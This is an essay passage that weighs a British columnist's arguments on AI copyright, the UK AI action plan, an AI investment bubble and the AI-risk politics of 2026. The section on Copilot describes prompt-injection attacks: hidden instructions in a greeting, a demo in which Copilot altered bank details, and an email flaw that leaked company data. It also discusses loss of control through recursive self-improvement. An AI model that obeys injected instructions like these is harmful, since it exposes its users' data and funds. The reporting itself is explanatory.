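The first American appeal court to rule on AI training came closer to his view. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a victory for Thomson Reuters over Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes in the legal database Westlaw, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) presents the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the judges stressed that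 Ross was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In early November Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still considered the law on AI training unsettled.

### Originality

Orlowski also objected to generative AI's effect on art. In the July column, he called it "a machine for erasing human originality" and wrote that it replaces that originality with "a bland derivative digital paste". He thought it rewarded lazy and dishonest people and punished the talented.

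The think tank Onward made the opposing case in *Permission to learn*. It argued that a model learns by analysing a large volume of public material, without reproducing or replacing the originals. It compared this to the way people have always learned to write by reading, and said that a tool that has learned the patterns of good prose can help someone who has ideas but little skill. Alsup had made a similar comparison with schoolchildren. Chhabria rejected it because a child who learns to write does not enable one person to produce countless competing books in almost no time.

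An experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, published the same month as Orlowski's column, gives some support to each side. Readers judged stories to be more creative when the writers could ask an LLM for ideas, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories were also more alike than those written without this help. That fits "bland" and "derivative" quite well as descriptions of a whole body of fiction, though not of any one author's work, and the experiment doesn't show that the writers who gained were lazy.

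Orlowski also made an argument about dignity, which he considered stronger than the economic one. He wrote of creative people that AI "violates their sense of self", and many of those protesting were individuals who had established their own identity rather than major commercial artists. Copyright is a poor remedy for this because it protects particular works but not style. A company could pay for every song it used and still sell pastiches that a songwriter found humiliating.

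### The opt-out proposal

The Labour government opened a consultation on copyright and AI in December 2024. It offered four options: leave the law alone, require licences, allow text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material) with few limits, or allow such mining unless the copyright owner objected. The government preferred the last option, which became known as the opt-out proposal.

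Under the scheme, a photographer would have had to learn that the rule existed, then reserve her rights in a form that software could read, ideally before an AI company's crawler reached her website. Other people might have posted her pictures on sites she did not control, where her notice would not appear. If a company ignored the notice, she could do little unless it disclosed what it had trained on. The government promised more transparency as part of the package, but nobody had a technical system that would have made the process easy. Meredith (2025), in *Defending property and our culture heritage against AI*, called the scheme "entirely unworkable" and said it would burden the smallest producers most. He spoke for newspaper publishers, who wanted AI firms to pay them.

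In *AI is about to pull off the heist of the century*, published by spiked in February 2025, Orlowski compared the proposal to making householders post a "Do Not Steal" sign before the law would count a burglary as a crime, "and then having to do the police work yourself". The point about police work is the better half of the comparison, since an owner can put up a sign fairly cheaply but cannot inspect a company's training data.

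Orlowski exaggerated when he added, "No other country in the world has proposed such a radical step." The European Union had adopted an opt-out in 2019. Japan allows much AI training with no general right to opt out. The British Conservatives' 2022 proposal, which he said they had "briefly toyed with", had no opt-out either. Australia was considering an opt-out in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

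Orlowski made his best economic argument against lobbyists who had warned that strict copyright would hold back drug discovery and advanced manufacturing. He quoted Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times, who pointed out that DeepMind built AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, using a public protein database, not Beach Boys songs. This answers the drug-discovery claim for systems like AlphaFold, but not for general-purpose LLMs, which do benefit from well-written prose. Anthropic would hardly have collected millions of books if they made no difference. But if the books are that useful, it is harder to explain why their authors should get nothing. Orlowski wanted licensing, as he had for personal data when he spoke to the Lords in 2017, and he noted that earlier technologies for storing and sending culture had led to new licensing markets that benefited both sides.

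Orlowski praised the campaign against the proposal in the spiked article but did not claim any part in organising it. That week all the major newspapers ran identical front covers, and musicians including Kate Bush released an album of recordings of empty studios, as Fortune (2025) reported. Orlowski called the silences more original than anything generative AI had ever created. His own newspaper had a commercial interest in the outcome, which helps explain how rival papers organised a campaign together so quickly but is no reason to dismiss the argument.

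The dispute continued in Parliament over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, although the bill did not itself contain the opt-out. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords, tried to add a duty on AI companies to publish lists of the copyrighted works they had used. The government used a procedural rule to remove her amendment in the Commons, as *Labour is making a catastrophic mistake by ignoring Elton John* (2025) recounts. Elton John called the people responsible "absolute losers", which TechFinitive's *Copyright versus AI in the UK* also quoted. The bill went back and forth between the two Houses until they compromised. The compromise, described in Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), required ministers to publish by 18 March 2026 an economic assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development.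 The bill became law in June 2025 without Kidron's duty.

On the day of the deadline Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Peter Kyle as technology secretary, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option". More than 10,000 people had answered the consultation and only 3% backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Orlowski had written that almost nobody but Big Tech supported the change, and this was true of those who replied. However, people with a grievance are more likely to answer consultations, so the result does not measure public opinion.

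Ministers had withdrawn a plan without choosing another. Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright* lists the subjects they left for further work, including digital replicas of real people, the labelling of AI content, and transparency. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. In its August 2026 response, the government promised to look at best practice. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked which minister was in charge. Her letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), notes that the government had still not set out what regulation it intended.

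### What Getty could not prove

Orlowski wrote in the spiked article that existing British law "obliges anyone using copyrighted material to acquire a licence". Apart from the ordinary exceptions, that is a fair account of the law on copying done in Britain. Where the copying took place proved important when Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

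Getty first claimed that Stability had copied its pictures to train the model. By the time of the trial it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* records, and it dropped the claim. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, do not store copies of Getty's pictures. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that an intangible thing can still be an infringing copy.

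A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised, so the technical question remains open. Smith allowed Getty to appeal and insisted that her order make clear she had not ruled on training, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* warns against expecting it to settle everything.

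The case is awkward for Orlowski's side. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls it ironic that Britain's strict law gives companies a reason to train elsewhere, and so puts them beyond the reach of British claims. Keeping copyright as it was, as Orlowski wanted, would not by itself make companies that train abroad pay British songwriters. Kidron had seen this problem, and an early version of her amendments would have applied British copyright law to AI services with links to the UK wherever the training took place.

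### Copilot and the birthday message

Companies also risked losing secrets. Orlowski's September 2024 column, *Our most valuable secrets are being exposed to a million eyes*, described a demonstration by Michael Bargury of the Israeli security firm Zenity. Using Microsoft's own demonstration site, Bargury got Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, to change a firm's bank details without the staff noticing.

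Carelessness was part of the problem, as companies were encouraged to give Copilot everything they had, including contracts, salaries and redundancy lists. This made it easy to find documents that few people would have come across by accident. Zenity estimated that a typical Fortune 500 company already ran about 3,000 Copilot bots, and that outsiders could operate 63% of private business chatbots. Zenity sells protection against such risks, but Microsoft did change the default settings.

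Orlowski thought LLMs had a deeper problem that could not be fixed. An LLM receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. He gave the example of a birthday greeting containing hidden hacking instructions, which the AI would follow. Researchers call this prompt injection. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that worked much as he had described. Until Microsoft repaired it, an attacker could send an email that made the assistant leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything.

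The underlying weakness remains in 2026. Developers have trained models to resist many injected commands, and careful companies limit what an agent may do without a person's approval. These measures make attacks harder but do not rule them out, and a successful attack can do more damage now that agents read email, browse the web and spend money.

Some of the column was less careful. Orlowski wrote that Recall, a Windows feature that takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, existed so that private information could "be fed to an AI model". The snapshots stayed on the user's computer, though the first version stored them so insecurely that an intruder could easily read them. He also enjoyed the nickname "Coparrot", because the assistant "simply repeats what it hears", but that description doesn't fit an assistant that can alter bank details. In March 2023 he had reassured readers that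 the machine follows our instructions, but he now complained that it would take instructions from anyone.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Orlowski wrote in the same column that ministers "need to stop fantasising" that AI would save the NHS and make public services efficient. They had already commissioned a plan to use AI in roughly those ways. Soon after Labour won the July 2024 election, Peter Kyle, technology secretary until September 2025, asked Matt Clifford to write it. Clifford, whom Orlowski had blamed in 2023 for frightening ministers about AI, now urged them to adopt it as fast as they could.

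The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January, made 50 recommendations. Clifford wanted the state to expand its computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, speed up planning permission for data centres in "AI Growth Zones", and open at least five valuable public datasets to researchers. Government departments would look for useful AI, test it in small pilots and spread whatever worked. He also wanted public support for British companies at the frontier of AI, so that the country would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Recommendation 24 was to make the rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's. The government said it would take all 50 recommendations forward, though Taylor Wessing detected slight reservations about two of them in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025).

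Clifford's case rested on what he called an asymmetric bet. If progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using the AI it had. If progress continued and Britain had not invested, other countries would make the important decisions. He said adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. The bet is sensible if the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain. Orlowski's September column quotes a counterargument from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who rated AI's likely effect on society at "minus six" on its current course and said that people who looked only at its benefits had not taken account of the harms. Clifford recommended action on the security risks and energy demands of data centres, but he did not estimate how much Britain could lose if the bet failed.

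By February 2026 an audit had found that 75% of the proposals had been delivered, which The Spectator Australia's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) called a rare level of success for Whitehall. The audit counted completed proposals, so its result is weak evidence about growth.

Orlowski's February 2025 article attacked the thinking behind the plan, the "facile arguments" about AI-powered growth, without naming the plan or Kyle. He said these arguments appealed to Labour because it had given up everything it once believed in and become "an empty vessel into which Big Tech can pour any fantasy it likes". Others criticised Kyle by name. In *AI is thrilling but we can't give it all our stuff*, Damian Collins, a former Conservative technology minister, complained that Kyle called for a workable solution on transparency while blocking Kidron's attempt to put one into law.

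Dunn's investigation for the New Statesman in April 2026 is the best independent evidence on how much influence the companies had. It describes a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Demis Hassabis told ministers, who had spent the autumn facing budget cuts, that AI could bring growth and a more productive state. Simon Case, then cabinet secretary, remembered "real enthusiasm" in the room. Kyle later spoke of a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector. The Tony Blair Institute, which had put the possible savings at £37 billion a year, gets most of its money from the foundation of the American software billionaire Larry Ellison. A senior political appointee told Dunn that realising AI's promise would mean trade-offs with other priorities, including "some of the more controversial areas like copyright".

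That last remark supports Orlowski's suspicion that ministers saw copyright as one of the concessions they would have to make. But in the rest of the story, Starmer's ministers had too little money and Hassabis offered what looked like a solution, which doesn't suggest an empty vessel.

Dunn also found more than £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy, mostly since 2022, and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. Some of the contracts predate the Labour government, and consultants are not the same as the companies that build the models. The peers' interests are even weaker evidence of industry capture, because the Lords repeatedly voted for Kidron's amendments.

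## The bubble forecast and the return of AI doom, 2026

In *2026 will be the year the AI bubble bursts*, Orlowski (2026) wrote on 2 January that the AI bubble would "almost certainly burst" within the year. An AI bubble means that investment and share prices in AI have risen far above what the technology will earn. He predicted disappointment both for investors, who had put a great deal of money into AI, and for ministers, who had hoped it would bring growth.

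He first argued that companies that had tried AI were disappointed, a point he had already supported with poor trial results in his July 2024 column on Microsoft. He thought agents, the industry's new hope, were failing too. Without a leap in productivity, customers would never pay enough to justify the spending, and some of the apparent demand came from AI companies financing one another's purchases. Chinese firms were meanwhile building models for a fraction of the price. He thought everyone should worry, because American growth now depended on AI spending and 20% of US wealth was tied up in the bubble. He promised that the fallout would be "spectacular", but didn't say how far prices would have to fall to count as a burst.

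### Failed projects and weak agents

Orlowski wrote that IBM had surveyed 2,000 businesses and found that three out of four AI projects failed. IBM had surveyed 2,000 chief executives, who reported in 2025 that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected. A project that saves half as much as its sponsor hoped is disappointing but hasn't failed. The 25% figure is still poor, given that many of the executives were judging projects they had backed themselves.

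He also cited "a survey by Carnegie Mellon University" in which agents failed 65 to 70% of office tasks. The study was actually a test in which researchers gave AI agents 175 jobs at TheAgentCompany, an imitation software company they had built with its own files, chat system and simulated colleagues. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished about 30% of the jobs, the best result at the time, so Orlowski's figure is roughly right for the leading agent of spring 2025.

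Such figures go out of date quickly. METR, a research group, measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI #157*, an issue of an AI newsletter, gives METR's early 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours and warns that the number is very noisy.

Some of Orlowski's anecdotes were exaggerated. Deloitte refunded the Australian government only the last instalment for a report full of AI errors, not the A$440,000 he reported, which was roughly the value of the whole contract. The AI-run vending machine at The Wall Street Journal gave away only one PlayStation, and it offered to buy stun guns rather than ordering guns. But he was right about West Midlands Police, who had cited a nonexistent football match in their case for keeping Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters out of Birmingham. The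 force had not admitted using AI when he wrote, but later that month its chief constable conceded that the reference to the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot.

### Arithmetic

Orlowski wrote that ChatGPT-5, released in August 2025, "still couldn't do basic arithmetic, logic puzzles or read analogue clocks". The clocks were a fair example, since even the best models of 2025 misread most of them. Users had also caught ChatGPT-5 getting simple sums wrong. But the remark was already misleading about what AI could do with numbers. The Decoder (2025) reported that an OpenAI system had solved all 12 problems at that year's top university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

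By the end of 2026 it was out of date. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and a computer checked it, although a mathematician disputes how much of the credit belongs to OpenAI. GeekRadar (December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shape of spaces, in papers dated 4 December.

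Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof, unlike the West Midlands report, can be checked by a computer. Agents can therefore fail thousands of times before anyone relies on the answer.

OpenAI's figures on its own research are a better guide to ordinary skilled work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

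These agents' success rate had doubled in seven months to 46%, though Orlowski could fairly point out that they still failed more often than not. That rate is far more useful in a laboratory than in a police force, because a researcher who can quickly spot the failed attempts still benefits from the ones that work.

### Has the bubble burst?

A collapse in AI spending would hurt Nvidia early, because its chips run most of the models. But on 17 November the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year before, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres supplied about 93% of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (November 2026). Anthropic was also preparing to go public that month, which companies seldom do during a crash.

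Rogelberg (2026), in *One AI bubble has already burst*, reported in March that John Higgins of Capital Economics thought there was a case that the bubble in share valuations was over. Technology companies' share prices had been falling relative to their earnings since about October 2025, and the ratio was at its lowest since the pandemic. If Higgins was right, that bubble had begun to deflate before Orlowski forecast its end, and without the spectacular fallout he predicted. Part of the fall also had the opposite cause to the one he proposed. Investors sold shares in software companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow because they feared that AI agents would replace the companies' products. Salesforce and ServiceNow each lost about 30% of their value in under three months.

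None of this rules out a bubble, because Nvidia's sales are other companies' costs. Rogelberg cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that capital spending on AI would reach $539 billion in 2026. If the buyers can't earn that money back, they will stop ordering chips and Nvidia's profits will fall. Higgins called this a rare kind of bubble, one in earnings. In such a bubble, shares look reasonably priced relative to profits that don't last.

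Circular deals make such a bubble harder to see. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. A deal like this can return the supplier's money to it as revenue before any outside customer has paid for anything.

Orlowski used some of his financial evidence carelessly. He cited SoftBank's sale of its Nvidia shares as a sign of doubt about the boom, but SoftBank was raising money to invest in OpenAI. He also cited the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who had calculated that computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. But Furman added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, which might have offset about half of the lost growth.

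Cheap competition is a better reason to fear for the investors. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. Customers benefit, but a company that has spent billions on a model may have only months to recover the money before a rival offers the same ability for much less. Orlowski exaggerated when he claimed that Asian models were outperforming American ones, as the best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026.

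When Orlowski made his case, its strongest part was the evidence on productivity. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries published in February 2026, found that about 70% of firms used AI but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a useful but modest gain.

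Individuals report much larger gains. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues found that 637 British and American scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though the tools they used are now very old. About 41% of the scientists also said their backlog of untested ideas had grown. *AI in Science* concluded that the bottleneck had moved to testing and checking, which would explain how people can save time without their employers producing much more.

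A crash would not prove that the technology had failed. Orlowski wrote that AI was "certainly not a technological advance on a par with the internet", but the internet had a bubble too. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while internet use kept growing.

### Burnham and the "tipping point"

In February Orlowski returned to effective altruism, which he had blamed in 2023 for the fear of AI. In *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, Orlowski (2026) attacked Anthropic's in-house philosopher, Amanda Askell, and the "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He presented the document as the product of a "misanthropic, ultra-utilitarian" movement. That description is odd, because the constitution forbids some actions however much good they might do, which a strict utilitarian would reject. It also doesn't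 grant Claude human rights, and leaves open whether Claude has any moral status at all.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, expressed the same fear on 30 November when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs. He warned that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI moved towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better ones without people in control.

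The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four "guardrails" Burnham wanted other countries to accept. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check their work. AI should serve good purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Burnham hoped to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain led the G20 in 2027.

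Orlowski replied three days later in *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (spiked, 2026). An NPC, or non-player character, is a video game figure that can only follow its script. He recalled how everyone had chuckled when an MP worried that an AI might kill all our cows. "Nobody's laughing now," he wrote, because what he had once called "QAnon for posh people" had become "the UK's default policy position on AI" and panic was the only respectable opinion.

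Burnham had told the committee that he once needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. Orlowski took this as a sign that Burnham was impressionable and had caught "the doom bug". Others, such as the Daily Mail columnist Sarah Vine, claimed to be even more frightened. Vine called Burnham "an Amstrad prime minister in an AI age", referring to a British maker of home computers in the 1980s. Orlowski also complained that Burnham had spent some 20 minutes on AI and said nothing about welfare, defence or geopolitics.

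Orlowski's main argument was a comparison with climate politics. In January he had called AI and "apocalyptic climate change" the two great faiths of the elites. He wrote that "tipping point", a favourite phrase of climate campaigners, was now being used in the same way for AI, to justify emergency action that bypassed ordinary political debate and made policies law without proper scrutiny. He added that global guardrails also appealed to politicians' vanity. The UN climate talks had created "armies of globe-trotting activists and bureaucrats", and Burnham envisaged something similar for AI, with Britain leading the world in regulation.

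The warning about scrutiny deserves an answer. Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which Britain set up under another name around the 2023 summit. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the institute's warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", reasoning that a government could use to justify almost anything.

But Burnham did not use it that way. He announced a cabinet committee, a set of principles for other countries to discuss, and an amendment committing the government to review whether a cybersecurity bill should cover government services. He also had the institute publish its letter so critics could read it. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel went much further with a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, but it still has to pass Parliament.

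The climate comparison also doesn't establish whether the danger is real. In climate science, a tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change reinforces itself. Recursive self-improvement would do the same, so the phrase fits whether or not campaigners like it. Whether AI companies are near that point depends on what is happening in their laboratories.

Burnham and his advisers were more guarded than Orlowski's account suggests. The institute wrote that it believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that it "remain[ed] highly uncertain". Burnham read that caveat aloud to the committee. He added that it was not "all doom" and he didn't wish to be alarmist, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

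Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is a better example for Orlowski, who quoted him as "incredibly worried" that AI could lead to human extinction. Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*, wrote more softly that Narayan had "suggested he is worried" about the possibility. Either way, his tone had changed since two months earlier, when he had complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

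Either fashion or events could explain the change. Ministers can worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks without believing in a god-like machine. In late November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

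### The calls for a slower pace

Much of the alarm in 2026 came from people building the technology, whereas in 2023 Orlowski could blame it on donors, advisers and officials. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that in September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would threaten human survival within 10 years at more than 10%. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that month with a similar warning.

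In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

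They are afraid because AI is doing a growing share of AI research. If agents can do 46% of the shorter research tasks today and most of the longer ones in a few years, each model could help to produce its successor faster than people can test it. The AI Security Institute saw evidence that such work by AI was already speeding up development, and found "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. But a few tasks that AI does badly can hold up all the others, and OpenAI's success rate on one kind of coding was 25%.

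In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that most of the insiders' predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. This is a good reason to ignore Hubinger's percentage, which nobody can check, but a weaker reason to ignore what researchers report about their own work, since outsiders know no more about it.

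David Sacks, the Trump adviser, was more suspicious still, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The plan suggests how the wolves in Orlowski's 2023 complaint could profit from regulating the sheep, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for risk assessments and outside testing, while a small rival may struggle to.

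The charge fits the waiting period less well, because a waiting period would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* (2026) reported that Amodei said the company had already delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. A long delay would do the company real harm. In February, however, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own, and in November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". At least some of the strongest supporters of regulation are clearly not acting on Anthropic's behalf.

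Orlowski's central claim has hardly changed. In December 2023 he wrote that governments were gripped by fear of "a technology that doesn't exist and may never exist", and he quoted the sentence again in December 2026. Nobody has built the god-like AI he had in mind, and Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* quoted even Hubinger as writing that "the risk from present models is low". But the absence of a god-like AI does not answer the institute's warning, which was about losing control of systems that companies are already using to build their successors.

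Timandra Harkness, a writer and broadcaster, was also sceptical but took more account of what had changed. She argued in UnHerd (2026) that even a superintelligent AI seemed unlikely to end all human life, and that trying to prevent one was futile. Yet she accepted that AI was beginning to act on its own initiative, "with no regard for human laws or morals", and wanted governments to make power grids and airports able to withstand it.

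Orlowski's explanation of the fear, that it brings people status, has also become harder to apply. It may fit a minister who changed his mind between October and December, but it is less convincing for the 1,100 employees, many of whom own shares in the companies they were asking the government to slow down.
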